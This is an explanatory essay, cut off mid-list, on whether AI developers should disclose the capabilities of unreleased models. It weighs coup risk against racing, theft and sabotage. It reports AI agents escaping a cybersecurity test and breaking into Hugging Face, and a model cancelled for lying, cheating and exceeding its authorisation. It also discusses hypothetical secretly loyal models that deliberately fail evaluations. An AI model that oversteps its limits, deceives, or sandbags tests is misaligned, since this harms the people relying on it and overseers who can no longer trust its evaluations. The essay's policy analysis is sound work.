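# Should AI developers have to disclose how capable their unreleased models are?

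## What unreleased models can do, and who knows it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), are companies or state projects that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable in existence. Before a developer releases a new model, its staff test it, write software with it and use it for research, including research on the model that will replace it. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini were each used internally for months before release. While a model is in internal use, outsiders know little about it beyond what the developer chooses to tell them. Since 2025, researchers, journalists and some developers have argued over whether that should change.

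Using a model inside the organisation that built it, before or without outside release, is usually called internal deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report from the safety group Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expected a growing number of systems to stay in internal deployment, some for their whole working life. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and its best released model.

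A capability lead, unlike a gap, is how far one developer's best model is ahead of its rivals' best, in capability or in months. A developer can have a wide gap and no lead if its in-house model is much better than the one it sells but still worse than what its competitors have. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders can test such a claim only against released models, but the true size of a lead also depends on every developer's unreleased ones.

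### How to state what a model can do

A capability level, which can take several forms, describes what a model can do but not how its developer made it.

The most familiar measure is the benchmark score, which a developer reports after testing the model on a fixed set of problems. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that its model Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score cannot show how much more the model could do. OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers during training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by a wide margin on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had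 reported before.

Another form is task length. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. GPT-5's estimate was around two hours for software work in August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, and the estimates for 2026 models are far longer. The measure is appealing because readers without technical knowledge can understand it.

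With a dangerous-capability threshold, the developer describes in advance what a worryingly capable model could do, then decides whether a new model meets that description. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. People judge whether a model has reached a threshold using benchmark scores and experts' trials as evidence, and their answer is yes, no or "cannot rule out".

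All of these results depend on which version of the model the testers had. OpenAI measured Astra on the V8 flaws with the fuller access it gives cybersecurity defenders under its Daybreak Blue programme. The ordinary product refuses some of the same work. One model can therefore do more for staff and vetted defenders than for paying customers, so any rule requiring developers to report what a model can do would have to specify which version it covers.

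Developers usually gather such results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests, known failings and safeguards. They don't always follow this custom. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and that OpenAI issued no card for GPT-4.1. A bigger limitation is that the custom applies only to released models, so a developer never has to write a card for a model it keeps internal.

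### One model from training to release

OpenAI published four dated accounts of Astra between 7 August and 3 September 2026, enough to follow who learned what, and when.

In July, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own through software tools) escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's. While Astra was still in training, only people at OpenAI could know how capable it was becoming.

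OpenAI staff ran internal evaluations in the first days of August, and on the evening of 6 August they concluded that they could not rule out the Critical level. The public heard the next day, when OpenAI told a reporter and then published its own post, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The post contained no scores. Rival companies and foreign governments got the same few sentences as the public, at the same time.

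OpenAI promised in that post to work with "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" on testing the model. Based on the published record, outside examiners became involved after the public announcement, though the record doesn't rule out an earlier private briefing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models before release when companies agree.

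Inside OpenAI, knowledge of what Astra could do spread in stages to wider groups of staff. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a large share of Astra work as still on hold until it met new security rules. Before most staff could use Astra models as coding agents, the models had to pass tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend) and go through a period of restricted use. Neither August post says when anyone at OpenAI first used Astra for ordinary work, so the posts don't show how long the internal deployment lasted.

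On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and this time gave evidence. Besides benchmark results, it described expert-led trials in which the model broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying machine, and went from an unprivileged account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI was also reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers, so those outsiders were learning more detail than the public.

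Release began two days later, 27 days after the first notice. A small group of testers got the advanced cybersecurity functions first, and more defenders were to get them later. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same day. It included a section on internal deployment, and OpenAI acknowledged in the card that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. By the end of September, OpenAI had amended the card on three dates, once to correct health-benchmark figures that came from a misconfigured test.

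### Models that stay inside

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, in October 2026 but cancelled it. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was to be a major improvement, above all in handling tasks without human help. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the cancellation to the model's shortcomings in staying within its authorisation and in telling users about the work it had done. This explanation describes the model's conduct but doesn't tell outsiders how capable it was.

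Another unreleased OpenAI model has no publicly known name. Fortune (2026) reported that it played a key part in the Hugging Face break-in and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Outsiders learned that the model existed because it did damage. OpenAI itself learned of the break-in only about a week later. That is a problem for any disclosure rule, because a developer can report only what it has noticed.

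Anthropic instead gave an outside organization, METR, access to benchmark scores for its unreleased models and interviews with its researchers. METR spent 11 weeks there and found capabilities improving about twice as fast as a year before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR identified three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. In *If it's not safe for the public*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Brinton used METR's chart to put the gap between internal and public models at about five points on Anthropic's in-house capability index. He dated each internal model from the day most employees could use it. The gap would be larger if he had dated them from the day the first team got access.

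But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Versions of a document can also differ by audience without visible redactions. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares two versions of an August report in which Anthropic estimated how much AI was speeding up its research. They can both be true, but they leave quite different impressions. The public version reads "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version METR read gives a central estimate just under two and adds that the company might plausibly be over it.

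The public learns the rest indirectly. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources told her Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. She also notes that some internal models become known through their results, as when an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, worked out with an unreleased version of Claude. Readers can infer from such evidence that unreleased models are more capable than public ones, but not much about the size of the gap.

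### What "disclosure" can mean

People who argue about disclosure often have different things in mind. A developer might reveal:

- **that a capability exists**, as OpenAI did on 7 August;
- **how it attained the capability**, including its algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better;
- **the model weights**, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that whoever copies them has the model;
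- **access to the model**, which lets outsiders use it while the weights stay with the developer.

Developers can disclose what a model can do separately from releasing it or explaining how they trained it. For most of August 2026, everyone could know that Astra might be dangerous, but almost nobody outside OpenAI could use it. Google did the reverse with Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving people access weeks before it published test results. Astra's system card covers training in a few general paragraphs that would teach a competitor nothing.

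Anthropic let METR publish how its unreleased models scored, but not how it was speeding up its work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said the company withheld "exactly what is driving the speedup" because publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

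Most of the dispute is about whether developers must reveal that a capability exists, rather than how to build it. The two kinds of disclosure overlap, since knowing that something is possible may help a rival, and the two sides disagree about how much it helps. Some proposals fall between the two. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation under which companies would tell the US government how they use AI to build new models. This would reveal more than a test score but much less than instructions for building a model.

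### The question, and the main answers

A disclosure duty would require a frontier developer to tell a specified audience, by a specified date, how capable its best internal model is. Apart from some legal duties, developers now largely decide for themselves whom to tell and when. Reformers disagree about what should replace this. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the public deserves to hear about a new capability closer to the time when the company notices it. Stix and colleagues would have developers write a system card before internal use begins and show it to cleared staff and government agencies. Amodei has proposed mandatory risk assessments that cover internal deployment, along with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access to a developer much like an employee's. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic,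 vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarises the plan.

Supporters of public disclosure want developers to publish how capable their best models are, whether or not those models ever go on sale. They fear an AI-enabled power grab, in which a small group uses advanced AI to seize or keep power illegitimately. They think a secret lead in AI capabilities makes this easier.

Defenders of secrecy reply that an announcement alerts foreign rivals and encourages racing, in which developers work faster or less carefully because a rival might get there first. They add that an announcement shows thieves which model weights are worth stealing.

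Others think disclosure is not enough. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the model has been available to the public for at least 90 days. There are also calls for open research and for models shared by several parties.

A developer could compromise between these positions by reporting only a capability tier (a broad band instead of detailed results), publishing after a fixed delay, or informing officials and auditors in confidence but not the public.

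## The case for disclosure: a secret lead could be used to take power

The main argument for disclosure is that a few people with sole use of an AI model far better than anyone else's might use it to take over a country, and nobody would try to stop them if nobody outside knew how good the model was. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They use "AI-enabled coup" to mean the most dramatic kind of AI-enabled power grab, in which a person or small group seizes control of a state. AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) treats the risk as one that could matter as much as misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their makers never intended. Stix and colleagues published a related argument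 in the same month as Forethought's report, starting from the question of how companies should govern the models they keep in-house.

The argument has five steps:

1. Developers use their strongest AI systems internally before anyone outside has them.
2. Systems that speed up AI research can widen a developer's lead without outsiders noticing.
3. A small group can turn a large enough lead in hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons research into political power.
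4. Outsiders who learned of the lead in time could do something about it.
5. To be prompted into action, outsiders need to know only what the model can do, and not how the developer made it.

The reasoning divides fairly naturally into these steps, though neither group of researchers numbers it this way. The evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

### Why the strongest models stay inside

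By 2026, few people doubted that developers use their best models before outsiders get them. Astra, Mythos and the three unreleased Anthropic models that METR identified are examples. The practice is older than the dispute. Stix and colleagues point out that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before its release in 2023, and they cite an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out.

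The more contentious claim is that this private period will get longer. Stix and colleagues give a commercial reason. The scarcest labour at an AI company is its own researchers, so once a model can do much of their job, the company may gain more by using the model itself than by selling access to customers, including competitors. A company that expects the first developer of human-level AI to take most of the market therefore has a motive to keep quiet until it gets there. Forethought adds a reason that applies even to public-spirited companies. A model that is good at hacking or weapons design is dangerous to release, so a careful developer will hold it back for longer, and only people inside the company will be able to use it in the meantime.

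These are forecasts, and developers have a strong reason to keep releasing models, since they need money to build the next one. Stix and colleagues also acknowledge that they found only limited public evidence about internal use.

### How a lead could grow unseen

A lead of a few months would matter less if every developer moved at the same speed, but the leader could use its model to speed up its own research. That model could help build a better one, which could then take over the work of building the next.

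Stix and colleagues give a worked example. They start from an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for the same performance to a third each year, so after *t* years algorithms are 3^t times as efficient. They then suppose that a company uses a strong model in its research and the yearly gain rises from threefold to ninefold. The company achieves a normal year's improvement when 9^t = 3, which happens after six months.

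They describe this as tripling the rate of progress. The yearly multiplier does triple, but the speed only doubles, so a year's progress takes six months rather than four. They chose the number to show the mechanism and didn't claim that anyone had measured it. Still, it isn't far from the doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic, although METR was looking at capabilities rather than the efficiency of algorithms. The more alarming part of the example comes afterwards, when each new system replaces the last one in the research and the rate goes up again.

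Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years did at recent rates. A four-month lead would then be as large as the gap between GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and ChatGPT. Forethought cites this estimate in a footnote, and it came from work Davidson had not yet published. It also assumes full automation, and the speedup that Anthropic estimated for its own research in August 2026 was far short of that.

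Outsiders have mostly followed AI progress by testing released models and watching companies buy chips and build data centres. Stix and colleagues argue that neither method would reveal a jump driven by software, because the company would be running unreleased models on hardware it already had. News also gets out through employees, but Forethought expects automation to reduce their number. Once AI systems do the research, senior leaders may be the only people left with access to the best model. In the worst case, those leaders could have a model that was secretly loyal to them and tell it to do badly on tests, so that even honest evaluators would understate its capabilities.

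Secrecy in 2026 was far less complete than that, because people talked to the press and some results from unreleased models became public. Supporters of disclosure face a harder problem if a model can fail tests on purpose, because a duty to publish test results does nothing about rigged ones.

### Turning a lead into power

Leaders of coups have always needed other people to cooperate. A general needs soldiers, and a president who defies the courts needs officials to carry out the orders. In established democracies, soldiers and officials usually refuse. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. Leaders could staff an army or a ministry with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could build systems that appear to serve an institution but are secretly loyal to someone else. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that helps them seize power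 by designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking computers. The first two risks are greatest once governments and armies have adopted such systems. Disclosure bears most directly on the third, exclusive access, which is dangerous even without that adoption.

Exclusive access matters because, if many groups had equally good models, each could use its own to keep the others in check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect access to narrow, both between companies and within them. Fewer organisations will be able to afford to compete, and they cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A government might also merge the remaining projects for security. Inside each company, ordinary employees may lose access to the most dangerous capabilities while the chief executive, or a head of state, insists on keeping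 it. Whoever still has access could command an enormous workforce. Davidson and colleagues calculate that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if the system used computing power as efficiently as the brain does.

To seize power, a group with far better hacking ability than anyone else could break into a country's military robots and drones, disabling some and taking command of others. It could also develop new weapons in secret and have machines build them, with no human workers to raise the alarm. Its force wouldn't have to match the whole army, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop everyone else from intervening. Or it could use the model in more conventional ways, for political strategy, propaganda and finding weak points in a constitution.

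Exclusive access also makes it easier to build secret loyalties into AI systems. A chief executive whose AI systems did all the research could order them to make the next generation loyal to him. Each generation could then pass that loyalty on, until a loyal system was installed in military hardware. Auditors with much weaker AI tools might never find out. The paper gives a fictional example, set in 2030, in which the director of a US government project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. On the advice of a model nobody else can use, he builds a hidden loyalty to himself into every later system. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, the director has the army's robots surround the White House.

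Stix and colleagues describe a slower version that might not involve a plot. A company with an AI workforce could outcompete human firms in one industry after another, faster than regulators could respond, while governments came to rely on the company for strategic work and advice. An executive with privileged access might begin with harmless uses and gradually move to personal ones. But Stix and colleagues cite Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how an outright coup would work, so the two reports aren't independent support for that part of the argument.

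All of these routes to power require AI that is better than the top human experts, as the Forethought authors say. The evidence is strongest for hacking, because of OpenAI's trials of Astra. But Astra took over one machine, which is very different from taking over many military systems at once, and the hacking route also assumes that an army has already handed its weapons to autonomous AI. A secret build-up of weapons would need materials, factories and electricity, which are harder to hide than software. On strategy and persuasion, the Forethought authors write that it's "not clear how much of an advantage AI will have over humans", but they would still rather not have one person be the only one to find out.

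### Could a lead last long enough?

Even if a dangerous lead opened up, it might close before anyone could use it. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a version of this point about Anthropic's Mythos, a model whose hacking ability led the company to restrict access. According to the post, other developers won't stay far behind for long, because AI capabilities have always spread quickly. It adds that as comparable hacking ability reaches competitors and eventually models that anyone can download, smaller groups will be able to cause targeted political disruption with less help. That is a good reason to worry about small groups but a weak argument for disclosure, because by then the capability is no longer secret.

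Forethought's own footnotes contain more evidence that leads shrink. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, so less wealthy groups can often reproduce the best results within one or two years. In the research group Epoch AI's dataset of notable models, the models with the highest training costs came from four organisations between 2000 and 2020 and from more than twenty since. Rivals may also steal model weights. Forethought acknowledges these points but still thinks the number of frontier developers is more likely to fall.

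How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast the leader is progressing. At ordinary speed, someone plotting to take power with a four-month lead would have a somewhat better model than everyone else and little time to exploit it. In Davidson's fast scenario, the same four months would equal three years at the ordinary pace. The leader could also extend the lead by buying more chips, lobbying for rules that held competitors back, or using the model to sabotage their training runs. A government that merged all the projects into one might create a lead of many years, according to the paper. The effects of a lead could also outlast it. If a company planted a secret loyalty in a model when nobody else could detect it, the loyalty would remain after rivals caught up, at least until someone had tools good enough to find it.

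The objection is therefore a good one if leads grow at 2025 speeds, but it gets weaker as AI takes over more of AI research. Amodei has described Anthropic's Mythos advantage as a lead of several months, which would be harmless at 2025 speeds but could be decisive if AI had taken over AI research. Much of the argument for disclosure depends on how likely that is.

### What outsiders could do in time

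Forethought argues that transparency would help more people notice the danger and intervene. If officials knew that a model could find flaws in military networks, they could have the flaws fixed before anyone exploited them. Legislators could demand information and insist that more than one body oversee the model's use. Armies could buy their AI from several suppliers. Auditors could look for secret loyalties in models while their own tools were still good enough to find them.

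Disclosure might also deter people from trying to seize power. The authors suspect that leaders may seriously consider it only when they see a clear opportunity, and a lead is a worse opportunity when rivals, officials and journalists know about it.

Regulators in other industries already oversee products before they go on sale. Stix and colleagues looked at how the US Environmental Protection Agency treats new chemicals and pesticides. A manufacturer that wants to try out a new chemical on a limited market must hand over all existing data on its health and environmental effects, and must state the maximum amount it will produce and the maximum number of people it will expose. A company needs a permit to test an unregistered pesticide, and the agency can refuse to grant one. These rules show that a government can ask for a product's test results, and act on them, well before the product goes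 on sale. They were designed to protect people from harmful chemicals, not to keep companies from growing too powerful, so they don't show that disclosure would prevent a coup.

The faster AI speeds up its own development, the more a hidden lead matters and the less time outsiders have to respond. Stix and colleagues warn that runaway progress would leave very little time to notice a new threat and react to it. An annual report would be of little use against a company that could make three years' progress in four months. Forethought therefore wants outside evaluators to see models before internal deployment begins, and safeguards to be in place by the time any AI system can meaningfully help with a coup.

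Knowing about a lead also doesn't guarantee the power to act on it. The world knew about Mythos, but Anthropic alone decided who could use it, including the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive work. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* credits the company with behaving responsibly but objects to one private institution distributing such a capability by its own criteria. Forethought accepts that knowledge is not enough, and would combine it with stronger company boards and contracts that let governments veto dangerous projects. Governments would still need disclosure first, because they can't veto a project they don't know about.

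### What outsiders need to know, and which outsiders

Most of these responses don't depend on knowing how the developer trained the model. For example, an official deciding whether to protect a power grid needs to know that a model can break into one. Supporters of disclosure can therefore ask developers to report capability levels without revealing algorithmic secrets. OpenAI's first notice about Astra was brief, but it gave anyone defending a network nearly four weeks' warning.

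A capability level can raise the alarm without showing whether anyone is abusing the model. Suppose two companies report identical scores. One lets thousands of employees use its model under supervision, while the other reserves the model and most of its chips for the chief executive. The second company is far more dangerous, and the scores don't reveal it. Forethought therefore asks developers to share more than test results:

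- what their models can do, including models they use only internally, and especially in AI research, military research, hacking, strategy and persuasion;
- who is using the models, for what purpose and with how much computing power;
- the model specification, a document that sets out how the developer wants the model to behave, along with evidence of how well the model follows it;
- their safeguards against an AI-enabled coup;
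- their own assessment of how large that risk is.

Secret loyalties are even harder to detect, because a disloyal model could score exactly as well as a loyal one. The paper recommends that auditors look for them by examining the inside of the model, its training data and ideally its training code, which comes close to revealing the developer's method. Outsiders can therefore raise the alarm based on a capability level alone, but a proper inspection requires someone trustworthy to see much more.

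If preventing coups were the only concern, the authors would make all the information on their list public. They concede that this won't always be possible, because some of it could endanger national security, help people misuse AI or give away a company's intellectual property. In those cases they consider it essential that developers still tell several trusted groups:

- a significant number of the developer's own employees;
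- officials in the executive branch of government;
- members of the legislature, including several people from every major party;
- expert bodies, such as independent auditors and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up to test models.

They would add academics, allied countries, civil society groups and journalists where possible. They also want legal protection for whistleblowers, in case a developer tells these groups less than it should. Auditors would need enough access to confirm that the information was accurate and that the developer had good reasons for anything it blacked out. METR had a similar role at Anthropic in 2026.

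The list is long because one of the paper's main concerns is a coup by a head of state. A developer that reported only to the president's staff could make that danger worse, so the paper insists on including the legislature and the opposition parties.

Stix and colleagues would share information with fewer people. Besides the early system cards, their plan would give the test results and the rules on who may use each model to staff with access and to a government agency, which might be able to veto some decisions. They also propose that researchers develop "coup evaluations" to test whether a model could help with a coup and whether it would. But they want to narrow access inside the company as models become more capable. That makes theft and misuse less likely, yet a small group of cleared staff who answer to a single agency looks uncomfortably like the concentration that Forethought warns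 about.

They differ most over what to tell the public. Stix and colleagues would give the public only a general outline of a company's safety rules, with little or nothing about what its internal models can do, partly because they think publishing more could encourage racing. Their report supports telling outsiders about unreleased models, but it doesn't support having developers publish how capable those models are.

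## The case for secrecy: rivals, racing, theft and sabotage

If a developer reports that its newest model can break into power grids, grid operators can start securing them, but foreign governments, competing companies and spies can read the same report. Defenders of secrecy think disclosure could persuade a foreign government to spend heavily on catching up, push competitors to cut safety work, show thieves which company to steal from, and provoke a hostile state into sabotaging the project.

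Much of this goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that openness about source code, safety techniques, goals and capabilities would each have different effects. Aschenbrenner was much more alarmed in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought American companies were guarding their work so badly that China could easily steal it.

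Most of Bostrom's warnings concern shared code and science, and Aschenbrenner mainly wanted to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets, rather than capability levels. Aschenbrenner was willing to discuss publicly the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, would arrive around 2027. Their arguments support hiding capability levels only if merely stating what a model can do causes some of the same harm.

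### Showing a rival what is possible

Bostrom points out that whoever first learns that an important technology has become feasible can benefit from that knowledge alone. A developer that announces a new capability gives this knowledge away, including to governments that want to catch up in AI and have to decide how much to spend on research that might fail.

Disclosing a model's capabilities could shrink its developer's lead by persuading rivals that a similar project would probably succeed. Suppose a foreign government could spend $10 billion trying to build a model that does AI research by itself. It values success at $30 billion but puts the chance at 20%, so the expected return is only $6 billion and it spends the money elsewhere. Then an American company announces that it has such a model. The government raises its estimate to 80%, which raises the expected return to $24 billion, and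 it funds the project. The company has revealed nothing about how it trained the model, but it now has a serious competitor that it might not otherwise have had for another year.

Aschenbrenner expects the Chinese state to change its mind in a similar way. In 2024 he thought its leadership was not yet convinced that AGI was near, which he called the "saving grace" for American companies with poor security. Once it was convinced, he expected China to spend billions of dollars and assign thousands of people to getting hold of American research. He also thought it might be able to build data centres faster than the United States. His precedent comes from the history of the atomic bomb, when the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements on graphite that might have corrected a German mistake. Bomb designers could use those measurements directly, which makes them more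 like an algorithmic secret than a test score.

An announcement changes a rival's plans only if the rival learns something new from it. AI Frontiers notes that China and Russia have already identified AI as critical to their national competitiveness. They can also test American models once those models go on sale. Early disclosure would mostly let them learn of a capability some months before they could test it themselves. Those months would matter far more if AI were speeding up its own development, but that is also when supporters of disclosure think the public most needs the warning.

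Governments and commentators also reveal a good deal to rivals. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States could run and secure such a project, notes that a US commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project for AGI". That call probably revealed more to Beijing about American intentions than a benchmark score would. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner's national-security story helps create the dangerous world it claims to describe.

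### Making competitors hurry

Bostrom considers a developer that has built a very advanced AI and needs another six months to design, install and test a way of controlling it. A developer two years ahead could take the six months, but one only a month ahead would be giving up first place to a less careful competitor. The same problem arises if safety makes the AI worse, for example by making it run a hundred times slower. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without safeguards.

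In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the risk of openness with a story. The careful Dr. Good works out how to build a superintelligence and decides to wait until the safety work is done, but puts the plans online. Dr. Amoral downloads them and switches the machine on. Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back is a milder, real example of how a lead can give a developer time to be careful.

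Dr. Amoral needs the plans, though, and a test score wouldn't help him build anything. So if disclosing capability levels makes racing worse, it must do so by changing what competitors believe. Suppose a company thinks it is two years behind the leader. It tests each new model for eight weeks, because rushing wouldn't put it in front. Then the leader reports results only slightly better than the company's. Eight weeks might now decide who gets there first, so the company cuts its testing to two. The leader hears about this, or guesses, and cuts its own testing too.

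Bostrom offers some theoretical support for this in a footnote. He reports that in one simple model of an AI race, more transparency about capabilities makes the race more dangerous on average, even if it reveals nothing that would help anyone design AI. This is the most direct argument in his paper for keeping capability levels secret, although he calls the effect of openness about capabilities "mixed". Stix and colleagues had a similar worry about racing when they proposed telling the public so little about internal models.

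Governments could behave the same way, with higher stakes. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials who believed they were losing might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI. For comparison, when Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit on acceptable risk at three in a million. Aschenbrenner thinks a country with a lead of one or two years would have a reasonable margin to get safety right, while one with a lead of one or two months would have none.

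The effect of announcing a model's capabilities depends on what competitors believed beforehand. A company that learns it is much further behind than it thought has less reason to skip tests, because skipping them won't help it catch up. If the leader keeps its progress secret, a nervous competitor may imagine that the race is closer than it is. Secrecy therefore protects safety work only when the gap is smaller than rivals think, and a company can't easily know what its rivals think.

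Bostrom also sees benefits in openness about capabilities. It could help people outside the company predict dangers and fund safety research where it is most needed. He tentatively concludes that letting many actors see further ahead would be good for the politics of advanced AI, and notes that they would need to know only projects' capabilities, goals and plans, not their code.

A deeper disagreement is whether a close race is good or bad. People who worry about coups see several developers with equally good models as a protection. Bostrom agrees that closer competition makes it less likely that a small group captures the future, but he thinks that, on balance, it raises the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, because the leaders can't slow down without being overtaken. He also worries about a world with many independent powers. If attack turned out to be much easier than defence,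 as it might with engineered microbes, someone would be more likely to use the technology as more people acquired it. Researchers already disagreed about this in 2016, when Krakovna's *Clopen AI* described many people as justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI.

Someone who fears a rushed, uncontrolled AI more than a coup can accept everything Forethought says about exclusive access and still prefer that the leading developer keep its capabilities secret. That preference makes sense only if the developer uses its lead to work on safety, which outsiders can't check without some kind of disclosure.

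### Showing thieves where to look

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of all the leader's spending on chips and researchers, which was approaching a billion dollars for a frontier training run in 2025. The theft may require a recruited insider or a software flaw that the victim will fix as soon as it notices the break-in, so a sensible spy agency wants to save either one for the right company and the right moment.

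The best time to steal a model is before release. AI Frontiers argues that a country trying to catch up with the leaders would have to take an internal model straight after training, because by the time a model is on sale its developer will be working on something better. A company that announces its capabilities early helps thieves choose both a target and a time. After OpenAI's first notice about Astra, almost four weeks before release, anyone who wanted to steal a model with advanced hacking ability knew that OpenAI was a good target.

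Aschenbrenner's worst case is the theft of a model that can do AI research, just before its owner starts using it to improve itself. A country that had been far behind could start the same process the next day. The owner would then have to hurry and would lose the time it had set aside for safety.

People who work on preventing theft agree that AI companies are badly prepared for it. RAND, an American research organisation, has published a scale of security levels for these companies that runs from SL1, enough to deter hobbyists, to SL5, which should hold off the world's best attackers. Google said in 2025 that it had brought its Gemini 2.5 model into line with SL2. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on LessWrong, says AI companies are far from able to stop a determined state and warns that the necessary measures would slow safety research a lot. Aschenbrenner cites a security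 expert who thought that China, if it made stealing a model's weights its top priority, would probably succeed even after private companies had done everything they could, and that only something close to a government project could bring the chance below 10%.

He wants data centres with no connection to outside networks, staff with security clearances working in secure rooms, several people's approval before anyone runs code, and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, co-leads a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that wants American companies to be able to reach SL5 within three years. *America's Superintelligence Project* draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special-forces operators, former state hackers and executives at the top AI companies.

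These people have a strong case for guarding the weights, but the case for hiding test results from the public is weaker, and doing so isn't on Aschenbrenner's list. Very few companies make frontier models, so a spy agency can find them without public announcements. An agency able to steal the weights could also read the company's internal messages, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that for most AI companies a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumes that China already downloads American companies' research and code every night. If he is even half right, a company that hides its models' capabilities keeps them from the public and its own government but not from China.

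Secrecy about capability levels might do more against criminals and smaller states, which can't watch every company and would benefit from a hint about which one to target. But ordinary security improvements can stop those attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues would focus on them because they think no company can realistically keep out a rival superpower. Trying would take years and drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. They consider posting dangerous weights online worse than a superpower stealing them, because nobody can take back posted weights and terrorists could use them.

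AI Frontiers also considers theft a risk, but it wants the US government to require companies to tell officials more about their most capable internal models and how they protect them. Its reason is that officials can't help secure models they don't know about.

### Provoking sabotage

A rival that can't steal a model might decide to ruin it. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments will see an approaching superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, as a threat to their survival. If the country building it loses control, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Either way, other countries have a reason to stop the project before it finishes. They could move up through increasingly drastic steps:

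1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
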